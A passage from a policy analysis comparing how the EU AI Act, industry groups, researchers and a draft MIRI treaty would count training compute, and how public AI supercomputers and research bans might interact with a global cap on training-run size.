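| Reinforcement learning: writing 1 trillion tokens of attempts and discarding half | 2 × 10^11 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Writing 4 trillion tokens of private training text and keeping half | 2 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^12 | 8 × 10^23 | Yes |
| **Total counted** | | **1.03 × 10^25** | |
| Training the earlier model on 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 | 6 × 10^24 | No |
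| 200 experiments on methods and scaling | 200 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^24 | No |
| A pre-training run that failed and left nothing to reuse | Assumed | 2 × 10^24 | Probably not |
| Repeating half of the forward pass in pre-training to save memory | ½ × 2 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 | 1.5 × 10^24 | No |
| A failed experiment in writing training text | Assumed | 10^23 | No |
| Training a reward model and running evaluations | Assumed | 2 × 10^22 | No |

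The Commission doesn't mention reinforcement-learning attempts or failed pre-training runs by name, so those two entries require some interpretation. Reinforcement-learning attempts are private text that a model generates for training. If the developer keeps none of the weights from a failed pre-training run, the run helps only through what the staff learned from it.

The model just crosses the threshold, and only because the discarded text counts. If the developer counted only the 2 trillion tokens it kept, the total would be 9.9 × 10^24. Publishing all the synthetic text would reduce the total to 9.5 × 10^24, if the exemption covers text that a developer publishes itself. Starting from the earlier model's weights would add 6 × 10^24.

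A treaty could use the rule about weights to stop developers from splitting a large run into smaller jobs. Without it, a developer could train a model for 10^24 FLOP, save it, and submit the next 10^24 as a new job. Under the European method, ten such jobs add up to 10^25 FLOP. The rule wouldn't affect the 200 experiments, because none of their weights go into the final model.

The European Commission accepts estimates that developers believe are accurate to within 30%. A good-faith estimate of 8 × 10^24 for this model could therefore be acceptable, even though the true total is above the threshold.

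Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. Under its timetable, it could impose fines from 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has said it will base enforcement on its guidelines, although they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. Enforcement gives developers more reason to count carefully, but the excluded research still doesn't count toward the total.

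### Other ways to count

The leading AI developers have their own rules through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Measuring Training Compute* excludes discarded versions of a model because the final model doesn't explicitly contain information from them. It also excludes repeated calculations and doesn't mention synthetic data. If developers took that omission to mean they could leave out all generated text, including reinforcement-learning attempts, the example would total 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

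Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to generate data only when the data depends on the current state of the model being trained. They cite AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on it took about 10^11, so counting only the weight updates would miss more than 99% of the compute. Their rule would include a model's attempts during reinforcement learning but exclude synthetic text that other models could also use. This gives 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the example. They acknowledge that excluding synthetic text is in tension with the Act, whose introductory text lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

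California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets a higher threshold of 10^26 operations. It counts the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, but doesn't list the experiments that come before the original run.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes the strictest rule, counting all the compute a developer uses on a project, including compute for teacher models and discarded versions. It argues that the Frontier Model Forum's exclusions would let developers hide large parts of their work. For example, if a developer trained five models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each and released only the best, the rule would count 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, because the choice depended on all five.

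Under their rules, the worked example comes to about 2 × 10^25, even without the 200 experiments. They would exempt open resources that a developer gets for free from others, and work that only reduces risks to society. They suggest still counting anything the developer itself released recently, for example in the six months before the project began, so that developers can't publish half-finished components just to remove them from the count. This could also stop the developer in the example from escaping the threshold by publishing its synthetic text.

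Even they consider basic research a grey area. They give no rule for whether the compute a company uses to develop a technique counts as training compute if the company later uses that technique in a model.

### Can developers trace synthetic data?

While the Commission was preparing its guidelines, industry objected to counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, argues that this compute has no direct connection to the data in the final training mix. Developers rarely use an entire synthetic dataset, and the submission calls it "technically infeasible" to isolate the compute behind the part they do use.

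Erben and colleagues make this argument in more detail. A developer might keep one generated answer in ten or one in a hundred, so the same finished example can take very different amounts of compute to produce. Datasets also outlast the projects they were made for. One public dataset, UltraFeedback, used 17 models, many of them closed, whose owners hadn't disclosed their compute.

The Commission's method avoids much of this problem. Because discarded outputs count, a developer can total the compute for the whole generation job, using chip-hours or tokens generated, instead of tracing the compute behind each surviving example. Public data, whose history is hardest to reconstruct, is exempt. For outputs purchased from a closed model, Casper and colleagues would accept reasonable estimates, as accountants do for assets without a market price, and would require an itemised report that an auditor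 could check.

These answers explain how to measure compute better than how to divide it among models that share a dataset. If a developer trains five models on one private dataset and counts all the compute used to generate it toward each model, the combined totals include that compute five times. If one model uses only a twentieth of the dataset, counting all the compute toward that model seems excessive, but the Commission doesn't explain how to divide it or how to distinguish discarded data from data saved for later. The objection is reasonable on this point, but it isn't a good reason to ignore generation altogether, since a developer that can generate trillions of tokens should be able to record how much compute that took.

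In its response to the consultation, the German research institute FIZ Karlsruhe pointed out that distillation leaves a different gap, because the student model's compute total doesn't include the teacher's compute.

### Research that belongs to no model

The 200 experiments in the example used 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which the hypothetical facility could provide in about six days. Suppose the experiments lead to a better training method that developers use in 20 later models. Dividing the experiments' compute equally among those models would add 10^23 FLOP to each total, or about 1% for a model like the one in the example. The European Commission leaves the experiments' compute out of all 20 totals.

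That is sensible for a law meant to identify risky models. An extra 1% would rarely change a model's classification, and a model doesn't become more dangerous because its developers needed more experiments to find the method. But the facility could use its whole yearly capacity on experiments like these, and none of it would count toward any later model's total.

The compute used to generate synthetic text would also not count toward any developer's model if the facility published the text, even though more developers could then use it. It would count toward a developer's model if the facility kept the text private and the developer trained on it.

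An operator could still borrow the Commission's categories by asking members to declare whether each job trains a model for release, generates training data, evaluates a model or tests a method, and then adding up the compute in each category. Unlike the European total, this would show how much of the facility's capacity went to methods research. It would work only if members answered honestly, because chip logs don't show a job's purpose. A compute budget for each user would also cover this research, and no one would have to decide which future model it belonged to.

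## Public AI supercomputers and the work they support

Public supercomputers already give each project a compute budget. Three existing programmes show how a shared facility under a global cap might decide what to host, though nobody has built one. EuroHPC, a European public body, offers companies and researchers time on its supercomputers through its AI Factories. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers access to machines owned by universities, government laboratories and companies. The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) includes Isambard-AI, the country's most powerful public computer, at the University of Bristol.

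NAIRR began as a pilot in 2024 and has since supported more than 800 research projects, according to the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The NSF is now setting up a permanent centre to run it.

### Grants in chip-hours

All three programmes grant time mainly in GPU-hours (one AI chip used for one hour). NAIRR applicants can also request storage, tokens from a commercial model or cloud credit (Dahan, 2026, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*). The grant is a total for the whole project, whereas a run-size limit applies to each training run.

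An H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, and the table uses that rate to convert grant sizes to FLOP. The grant sizes come from the University of Bristol's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*; *Procurement*, by Sovereign AI, a UK government programme that backs AI startups; and *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), by IT4Innovations, a Czech supercomputing centre.

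| Route | GPU-hours per project | FLOP if the chips are H100s |
|---|---|---|
| UK Gateway | Up to 10,000 | 1.4 × 10^22 |
| UK Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 | 2.9 × 10^22 |
| UK AI Open Access | 50,000–1.4 million | 7.2 × 10^22 – 2 × 10^24 |
| UK Sovereign AI | Up to 1 million | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| EuroHPC Playground | 5,000 | 7.2 × 10^21 |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane | 10,000–50,000 | 1.4 × 10^22 – 7.2 × 10^22 |
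| EuroHPC Large Scale | 50,000–2.4 million | 7.2 × 10^22 – 3.5 × 10^24 |

The conversion is rougher for EuroHPC because its machines use several kinds of chip. NAIRR isn't in the table because, according to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it has no defined upper limit.

Typical awards may be smaller than the sizes on offer. The UK's *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, had about 8 million GPU-hours to distribute, enough for 160 projects of the minimum size or five of the maximum.

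A project with the largest UK grant could use all of it on one run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice what a 10^24 FLOP limit would allow. The run would take 11 days on all 5,448 of Isambard-AI's chips. A budget in GPU-hours therefore doesn't replace a limit on run size, but it does cover the failed experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement-learning attempts that a run-size limit misses.

### What applicants have to explain

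A full NAIRR request is a proposal of up to three pages. Applicants describe their scientific goal and methods, calculate how much compute they need, list their team and explain how they will share the results. At least two reviewers then judge whether the project is feasible, needs the machines and fits NAIRR's focus areas, one of which is creating open-source AI tools, models, datasets and methods.

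Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, show applicants a sample request labelled "Excellent". The team asks for 50,000 GPU-hours, plus time on another type of chip, for about 200 training runs. Half of the time is for a task called "efficient transformers". One of the team's earlier training runs took about 500 GPU-hours on A100s, which have roughly a third of an H100's peak speed. At 40% utilisation, that is about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1/4,000 of a 10^24 FLOP limit. The model's name is hidden in the slides, so it may be a specialised scientific model, but a developer of language models might also want a more efficient Transformer.

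Smaller grants involve less scrutiny. One staff member gives each application to the Gateway route, run by the UK's public research funder, a "light touch" review, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. The reviewer checks how the project uses AI in a new way, what it will produce and which government priority it supports. Suggested topics include making algorithms more accurate, faster and less resource-intensive, and generating synthetic data. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access* describes a brief application for its smallest grants, followed by eligibility and technical checks, all within two working days.

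The published NAIRR and UK criteria do not require reviewers to consider whether a project would make AI systems in general more capable. The closest criterion, on ethical and responsible research in the *AI open access call*, is one applicants could satisfy without discussing general capability. Some routes favour work that advances general capability. Sovereign AI lists "compute efficiency" and "next-gen models" among its focus areas, and *Access calls for AI Factories*, from LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer centre in Finland, lists developing large-scale AI models among the scheme's goals. This makes sense for governments that want more AI research and have not agreed to a cap on training-run size.

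An operator under a cap could use similar application forms with different criteria. Applicants already describe their methods and estimate their compute, which is much more information than chip logs contain. NAIRR also publishes each project's title, abstract and allocated resources, so an outsider could estimate how much of NAIRR's compute goes to general AI methods.

The operator could check these descriptions too. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* allow people to use Isambard-AI only for the project they described. Users must provide information about their data and results if the university reasonably requests it to check compliance, and the university can suspend their access if they seem to be breaking the terms. Similar terms would help a shared facility catch someone who lied about a job's purpose, but not a researcher who honestly set out to improve a scan-reading model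 and found a training method that works just as well for chatbots.

### From a public machine to a commercial model

Public compute sometimes goes directly to a commercial developer. Tarre (2026) reports in *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* that the British startup Cosine received 500,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI to train a coding model. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* calls the planned model, Lumen Sovereign, a "frontier coding model" and says Cosine aims to deliver it in late 2026.

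Cosine's grant converts to

500,000 × 1.44 × 10^18 = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

That is 72% of a 10^24 limit, so it would pass a screen even if Cosine used every hour on one run. It is also about a fiftieth of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B, so a model trained with this grant alone would be well below frontier scale. To compete with the strongest coding models, Cosine would probably need to start from an existing model or find more compute elsewhere. Under a cap, the grant would be an example of public compute helping a company build a better permitted model.

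Tracing a published method or dataset from a public machine into a frontier model is much harder. The original paper has to name the machine, and the later developer has to say that it used the result, which the leading closed developers seldom do. NAIRR's reporting can't fill this gap, because projects normally last no more than a year and the researchers' last required report is due when the project ends. A company might adopt the method two years later without telling anyone.

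This makes the fourth condition for an indirect subsidy, that a later frontier run uses the result, the hardest to check. In the sample NAIRR request, for example, the team would have to share its results, so a frontier developer could obtain them. But even if the project succeeded, its training runs would be far too small to prove that a more efficient Transformer would keep its advantage at 10^26 FLOP.

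### Would the work have happened anyway?

Public programmes try to choose work that would not happen without them. *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), a call for university and public-sector researchers, required applicants to show that a shortage of compute, not expertise, was holding back their progress. The later *AI open access call* has a similar criterion. *The NAIRR Pilot*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says NAIRR's resources should help support AI research that the private sector may neglect.

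If reviewers apply these criteria well, a large share of the projects should meet the first condition for an indirect subsidy. A facility that funded only research nobody else would pay for would be more likely to speed up frontier training than one that funded work that companies were about to do anyway.

It is hard to tell how well the reviewers choose. Applicants have an incentive to say they can't proceed without a grant, and high demand for free compute doesn't show that they need it. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months, for over 67 million GPU-hours. Meeting those requests would take all of Isambard-AI about 17 months. At $2 per GPU-hour, the average request was worth around $670,000, which some of these startups could presumably have raised from investors. Cosine's grant was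 worth about $1 million at the same rate, so it may have saved the company money without changing what it built.

Companies on the UK's standard routes must also pay part of a project's cost. A small company doing industrial research can receive compute worth up to 70% of that cost, so with a Gateway grant worth $20,000 it must spend at least $8,600 of its own money. This discourages frivolous applications, but a company willing to pay its share might also have been willing to pay the rest.

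A project that is impossible for its own team can still be easy for a frontier developer. The largest UK grant provided 1.4 million GPU-hours, and OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 could do that much work in 50 minutes. OpenAI could therefore get the result without public help if it wanted to. Public research helps such a company mainly when its own staff hadn't thought of the idea or had judged it unpromising.

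Companies may neglect a topic, such as a method for analysing a rare type of scientific data, because they think it won't help them build better models, and often they will be right. So the projects that most clearly need public support may also be less likely to produce results that are used in a frontier training run. But companies also overlook good ideas, and a single one could matter more than all the other projects.

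### Should the facility publish its results?

According to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, NAIRR expects researchers to publish their results and make all of a project's products public as far as possible. The University of Bristol likewise requires users of Isambard-AI to make their results freely available, partly to comply with UK law on subsidies. Public funding for a company's research could give it an unfair advantage, and publication lets its competitors benefit too.

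A shared facility would have even stronger reasons to publish. A small member state might have only a few researchers, so it would benefit mostly from other members' work. Publication would also let members check one another's results and see how each used the chips. If the facility kept its research secret, each member might suspect that the others were preparing for the end of the cap.

But published results are available to everyone, including developers outside the agreement. If a published method cuts training compute by a tenth, one outside developer who trains a model with 10^26 FLOP saves as much compute as a hundred members combined who each train a model at the 10^24 limit.

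Keeping the method inside the facility would reduce this risk, though a secret shared among hundreds of research teams probably wouldn't last. The facility could instead release finished models and withhold generally useful training methods. Hospitals, for example, can use a scan-reading model without knowing how its developers trained it. But other researchers would lose much of what they want from a paper, and someone would have to decide which methods are generally useful, often before anyone had tested them at scale.

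Private ownership doesn't solve the problem either. NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* tells researchers who expect to produce commercially valuable intellectual property to make arrangements with a computing provider that can accommodate it. The British government obtained an option to invest in Cosine's next funding round. Such arrangements can give the public a financial return without publication, but the owner of a good method can still sell it to a frontier developer or use it to become one.

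### MAGIC and the exclusive alternative

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a very different institution, MAGIC, which would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match or outperform people at most kinds of work. Member states would ban everyone else from training models above a compute threshold (the suggested figure is 10^24 FLOP) and would lower the threshold as algorithms improved. Companies and universities could still build smaller, specialised models.

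MAGIC's scientists might look for ways to achieve the same abilities with smaller models, which may be easier to understand and control. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that if such techniques became public, other developers could use them to make the largest models much more capable. They therefore want MAGIC to vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from member states.

Alongside this vetting, security would be very strict. Scientists would work in separate groups, sign non-disclosure agreements backed by possible imprisonment, and accept limits on similar work after they left. Member states would share in MAGIC's products, such as medical discoveries, once MAGIC had verified that they were safe to release. The proposal acknowledges that secrecy has drawbacks. A variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than a single centre, so it also considers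 a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories.

MAGIC would control its own results better than an open facility could, but its vetting wouldn't cover research elsewhere. A university with eight H100s could still develop and publish a new optimizer, as Muon's developers did. MAGIC could then use the optimizer to train the world's only legal frontier models, and a state or company secretly breaking the ban could use it to train illegal ones. The optimizer would also improve everyone else's models below the threshold.

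In some versions of the proposal, MAGIC would also run a "compute bank" that outsiders could use remotely. This would be close to the shared facility considered here, and its operator would face the same problem with permitted jobs. Hausenloy and colleagues want the bank to monitor both how people use its models and how much compute they use, but they don't say whether it should publish the outsiders' results. Applying MAGIC's own vetting to those results would keep more methods away from developers who break the ban, but it would sacrifice the open research that makes public supercomputers useful to people who don't have their own.

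## An agreement that restricts research as well as run size

MAGIC would vet its own scientists' research but would not restrict most other research. MIRI's draft agreement, which is the source of the 10^24 FLOP limit in most of the examples so far, would restrict AI research in every member state. Scher and colleagues offer the draft as an illustration for governments and call its numbers guesses. They released the full text in November 2025 and published a revised version of the main paper in July 2026.

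### Rules for each size of job

The United States and China would lead the agreement. A technical body would run it day to day, and either country could veto that body's decisions.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Training run from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
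| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP, including any further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned |
| Cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only at a declared, monitored site |

For a run in the monitored range, a developer would give the technical body access to all its code and training data, along with an estimate of the run's FLOP. Inspectors from both leading countries would be on site, and each would have to approve the run in writing. They could later pause the run or ask for copies of the partly trained model. The commentary beside this article contradicts it by describing reporting without approval.

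The limit on post-training exists because developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 and released the weights of many of them. Governments can't stop people from using those models, but they might stop large modifications. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of its 32-billion-parameter student on R1's answers took at most 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so the limit would still have allowed it. Khatri and colleagues' longest reinforcement-learning run, at roughly 9 × 10^22 FLOP, would have fallen just under the limit.

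INTELLECT-3 is a harder case. Its weight updates could have taken up to 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, and most of its chips were generating attempts instead of updating weights. The draft counts reinforcement learning and self-play as training but doesn't specify whether the compute used to generate attempts counts toward the total.

The technical body could make exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and other work it considers safe. An exception could allow a run above 10^24 FLOP or make approval the default for a smaller one. The hospitals' scan-reading model, at 10^22 FLOP, would probably qualify for an exception.

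### Checking what the chips are doing

Article VII covers how members use their chips. The operator of a monitored site would declare its workloads, and the technical body could rerun some of them to check the declarations. Inspectors could also use cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and monitoring devices on the chips. If they still couldn't rule out prohibited work, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

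Rerunning jobs would give a shared facility much better information than its chip logs do. A member couldn't declare that it was training a model to read scans and then train a chatbot, because the declared code and data wouldn't reproduce the result. But a rerun can't reveal what a member plans to do with the result of an honestly declared job. A scaling-law experiment would match its declaration even if the member planned to use the results for a run of 10^26 FLOP after the agreement ended.

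The article is also mainly about training. Training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so one option is to connect chips with cables that are too slow for training but fast enough for inference. Chips connected this way could still generate a trillion tokens of synthetic data or be used to check the difficulty of thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks.

Scher and colleagues left inference unrestricted because, in August 2025, existing models didn't seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence much through inference alone. They say governments would have to control inference too if a model could substantially automate AI research. Claude now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, so that assumption is much weaker than when they wrote it.

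### Controlled and Banned research

Article VIII restricts five kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or greatly reduce the compute it needs
- methods for training across many small clusters, or for evading the compute limits
- kinds of AI other than machine learning
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

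The technical body would classify each restricted project as Controlled or Banned. Researchers could continue Controlled work under monitoring, but would have to let the body review it. Members couldn't carry out Banned work or help others do it, whether by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it, or by providing chips. A shared facility that hosted a Banned experiment would break the agreement even if the experiment used only one chip for an hour.

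Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted. The July 2026 version puts more emphasis on keeping the restrictions narrow. Scher and colleagues now describe limits on some machine-learning research that might later extend to other kinds of AI. But they still refer readers to the full articles, which cover other kinds from the start.

It is unclear how much ordinary research Article VIII would catch. Its text covers methods that "dramatically" reduce compute, while the commentary says a ban would need to cover all research that might make training more efficient. A method that saves 10% isn't dramatic, but ten such methods would together cut compute by 65% if their gains didn't overlap, which is about a year of efficiency progress at the usual estimate.

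Under Article IX, which covers enforcement, each country would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers near the boundary of restricted research, punish violations and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. A researcher working on scan-reading AI, for example, could report stumbling on a better way to train chatbots. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where former AI researchers live and work, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

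### The gap below 10^22 FLOP

Inspectors would compare a run's code with the list of approved methods only if the run used at least 10^22 FLOP. A researcher could test a new optimizer in a smaller run without anyone checking the code. The research might still be illegal, but officials would have to learn of it from interviews, informants or intelligence.

Much of the research behind current models used less compute than the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP. More than half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue each took less than 2 × 10^21 FLOP in total to develop, and an early NanoGPT speedrun used 2,500 times less than the threshold. MIRI admits it is gambling that illicit research won't make superintelligence possible with 10^22 FLOP. It chose that threshold partly so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident.

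The list would do more to stop people from confirming and using discoveries than from making them. Moonshot trained Moonlight with about 10^23 FLOP to learn whether Muon worked in a larger model. If Muon had been invented after the agreement began, inspectors would have rejected that run, and Moonshot would have had to guess from models trained with at most a tenth of the compute. A developer with a secret method couldn't use it in a legal run above 10^22 FLOP without showing it to the inspectors. The developer could save the method for a secret run or until the agreement ended.

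### Why restrict research at all?

Scher and colleagues give three reasons:

1. Steady progress weakens a compute limit. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, so does the size of the clusters that governments must monitor. After three years, they would have to monitor clusters with less computing power than a single H100 to get the protection that the 16-chip limit gives today. The July 2026 version adds that monitoring people's home computers would be wrong even if it were possible.
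2. A breakthrough could arrive without warning. By one estimate, the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress at once.
3. A different kind of AI might need far less compute than today's models, and limits on chips would then do little to stop it.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. He also worries that they might fail, because researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate and governments could hide research in classified programmes. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since people can't be made to forget a published method.

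"A few months" is probably too short unless governments set the limit just below the point of danger or methods improve very quickly. If methods become 3 times as efficient each year, a run at the limit would perform after six months like one 1.7 times as large. At 60 times a year, the highest estimate Barnett cites, it would perform like one nearly 8 times as large. The case for restricting research is much stronger if the limit has to last for years, as MIRI intends.

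Restricting research without limiting compute might not work either. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that many past methods helped more as training runs grew. If developers could keep building larger models, they would keep getting more out of methods they already had. Forethought calls this moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress alone would be ineffective.

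The same pattern is a reason to doubt that a research ban is necessary once run size is limited. Gundlach and colleagues expect progress to slow when models stop growing, and if it slows enough, the limit alone would achieve much of what the ban is meant to achieve. But small models have continued to improve quickly in recent years, so governments would be taking a risk if they relied on this slowdown.

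### Five rules compared

Barnett describes two other ways to limit research through compute. A periodic budget would limit the total operations a user performs, including inference, for example to 10^21 FLOP a month. A hardware cap would limit the total speed of the chips a user can have. His example is 5,000 trillion operations per second, or five H100s.

The table compares these rules with a run-size limit, an approved-methods list and a ban on research topics. It treats each rule separately, although the MIRI draft combines several of them.

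| Rule | Scaling-law experiments | New algorithms | Environments | Synthetic data | Legitimate work it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-size limit of 10^24 FLOP | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | The largest scientific and medical models |
| Budget of 10^21 FLOP a month | Catches a full series | Catches those that need a lot of compute | Catches large automated projects | Catches large datasets | Medium-sized specialised models |
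| Hardware cap of five H100s | Slows a full series | Catches methods that need many chips | Slows large automated projects | Slows large datasets | Running the largest open models |
| Approved-methods list, from 10^22 FLOP | Catches only tests of new methods | Catches large tests, misses small ones | Catches only new training techniques | Catches training on data made in a new way | Specialised models that need a new design |
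| Topic ban | Catches those meant to improve general-purpose AI | Catches general-purpose methods, if officials find them | Depends on their purpose | Depends on its purpose | Some safety research, and work to make AI cheaper to run |

A budget of 10^21 FLOP a month is about what one H100 can do at 40% utilisation, so the hypothetical facility could serve around 10,000 users. One user would need nearly 12 years to repeat the scaling-law series assumed for Meta, and more than five years to write a trillion synthetic tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model. But one month's budget would be enough to generate DeepSeek's dataset of worked answers, do 250 early speedruns, or run about 49 difficulty checks, each covering 1,000 short reinforcement-learning tasks.

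The budget would also make the hospitals wait ten months to finish their 10^22 FLOP model. An operator could give them more compute, as today's public supercomputers do for approved projects, but it would then have to judge each project's purpose. It would also have to stop users from pooling their budgets, because twelve colleagues with separate accounts could otherwise finish the scaling-law series in a year.

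A hardware cap limits speed, so users can get around much of it by running jobs for longer. Five H100s could train the scan-reader in 58 days. The cap would be better at stopping research on how to spread training over hundreds of chips, because nobody can test that properly on five. It would also stop people from running some already public models. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at around a terabyte, and five H100s hold only 400 gigabytes.

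An approved-methods list is more precise, but it does little to limit how much a member produces with old methods. A member could use an approved recipe to generate ten trillion tokens of text, or build a million environments with existing tools. The draft's definition of a method includes data generation and data curation, so inspectors might object when someone trains on data made with a new technique, but they would not object to a larger quantity of data made with an approved one.

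Only a topic ban could restrict valuable research that uses almost no compute. Such a ban is also the hardest of the five to enforce, because officials have to know what people are working on and why.

### Where general research begins

General and specific research are hard to tell apart in advance. The Transformer's inventors introduced it as a system for machine translation. Under Article VIII, they could have argued in good faith that translation was a specific application, and the officials reviewing their project might well have agreed. The method's wider importance became clear only later.

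To address this, the draft would let officials adjust the boundary between permitted and restricted research. Researchers could ask whether a project is allowed, and in an emergency the head of the technical body could change the boundary immediately for up to 30 days. This would help with familiar topics, such as a proposal for a faster language-model optimizer, but not much with unexpected results, which someone has to find and recognise before reporting them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a later MIRI paper on enforcement, takes no position on where the boundary should lie.

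Safety research poses a similar problem. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions after years of successful research on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Alignment researchers need to train models and test new methods. Anthropic, for example, gave its agents the safety problem of how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, and a good solution would also be a better training method.

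The draft allows exceptions to its training limits for safety evaluations, but Article VIII has no explicit exemption for safety research. The technical body could classify safety research as Controlled and let researchers continue under supervision. That seems workable for a few large projects, but it would heavily burden the many small ones that a shared facility might host. It would also give capability researchers a reason to describe their work as safety research.

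### Could anyone verify a ban?

Verification would be easiest if only a few people could do the research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to developing frontier models. Interviewing all 5,000 twice a year would take 10,000 interviews a year, which two large governments could manage. Interviewing the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences at the same rate would take 140,000.

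It also helps that researchers need chips to test their ideas. But the draft *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* acknowledges that a few people with ordinary hardware might develop a different kind of AI without anyone noticing. It also considers the likely automation of AI research. Officials can interview a scientist or notice that she has disappeared into a military laboratory, but they can't do the same with thousands of copies of a model. A government would need far fewer people for a secret programme if AI agents did most of the work.

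A country that suspected another of breaking the agreement could request a short-notice inspection. The draft allows up to 20 of these a year in each country, but the agreement's governing council would have to approve each one by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories. To compensate, the draft provides for independent intelligence gathering, and for protection and asylum for whistleblowers.

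### The cost to small researchers

The draft still spares small researchers who do ordinary training, and its 16-chip limit is generous for an individual, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. But a ban on research topics applies however few chips are used. A student who invents a better optimizer on one chip could break the law, even if her largest model is far too weak to harm anyone.

Such restrictions have precedents in the United States. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. In 1979, the government tried to stop a publication from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the courts settled whether the law violated free speech. The government also used arms-export rules to restrict cryptography until 1996.

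The nuclear comparison suggests that governments can restrict knowledge, but far fewer people ever had the means to work on bombs than on AI. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, had 8 million users in April 2025. Scher and colleagues would start by restricting funding and publication, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. They also cite a programme that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. Paying AI researchers to change fields would probably cause less resentment than tracking their movements.

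In the July 2026 version, Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to monitor researchers. They argue that the alternative is worse, because between one and ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument is strong for someone who thinks superintelligence is likely soon, but someone who doubts that would have to accept a definite loss of freedom to prevent a danger that may not arise.

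### Would progress jump when the cap ended?

*Pause For Thought*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the "compute overhang" argument that critics make against a pause. A pause might slow algorithmic research slightly, but chips would keep improving. When the pause ended, companies would rush to use the better chips, and several months of gradual progress would arrive in one jump, leaving people less time to notice problems and respond to them.

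AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that this happens only if the limit ends suddenly or developers find a way around it, and if developers can also catch up with where they would have been without it. They might not catch up fully, because they learn from each generation of models. A run of 10^28 FLOP would probably go better if the same company had completed one of 10^27 a year earlier. Companies also pay for each generation with revenue from the previous one, which the limit would reduce.

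History offers little support for the idea of a jump. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* reports finding no technology that stalled and then quickly returned to its old trend. The discussion below the post mentions land speed records as a partial case, though the fast progress didn't last. The US Navy between the world wars may be another, but other great powers' navies showed no such pattern. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a stalled technology usually loses its researchers and suppliers. Under a run-size limit, chipmakers would still have customers, and a shared facility would keep researchers at work.

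The size of the jump also depends on the research rules that accompany the cap. Suppose a cap of 10^24 FLOP lasts three years, methods improve threefold each year if research continues, and a developer can afford a run of 10^26 FLOP on the day the cap ends. The table gives the compute needed to train equally capable models with the original methods.

| Rules during the cap | Best permitted model at the end | First run after the cap | Jump |
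|---|---|---|---|
| Run-size limit only | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 100 times |
| Run-size limit and approved-methods list, while research continues | 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 2,700 times |
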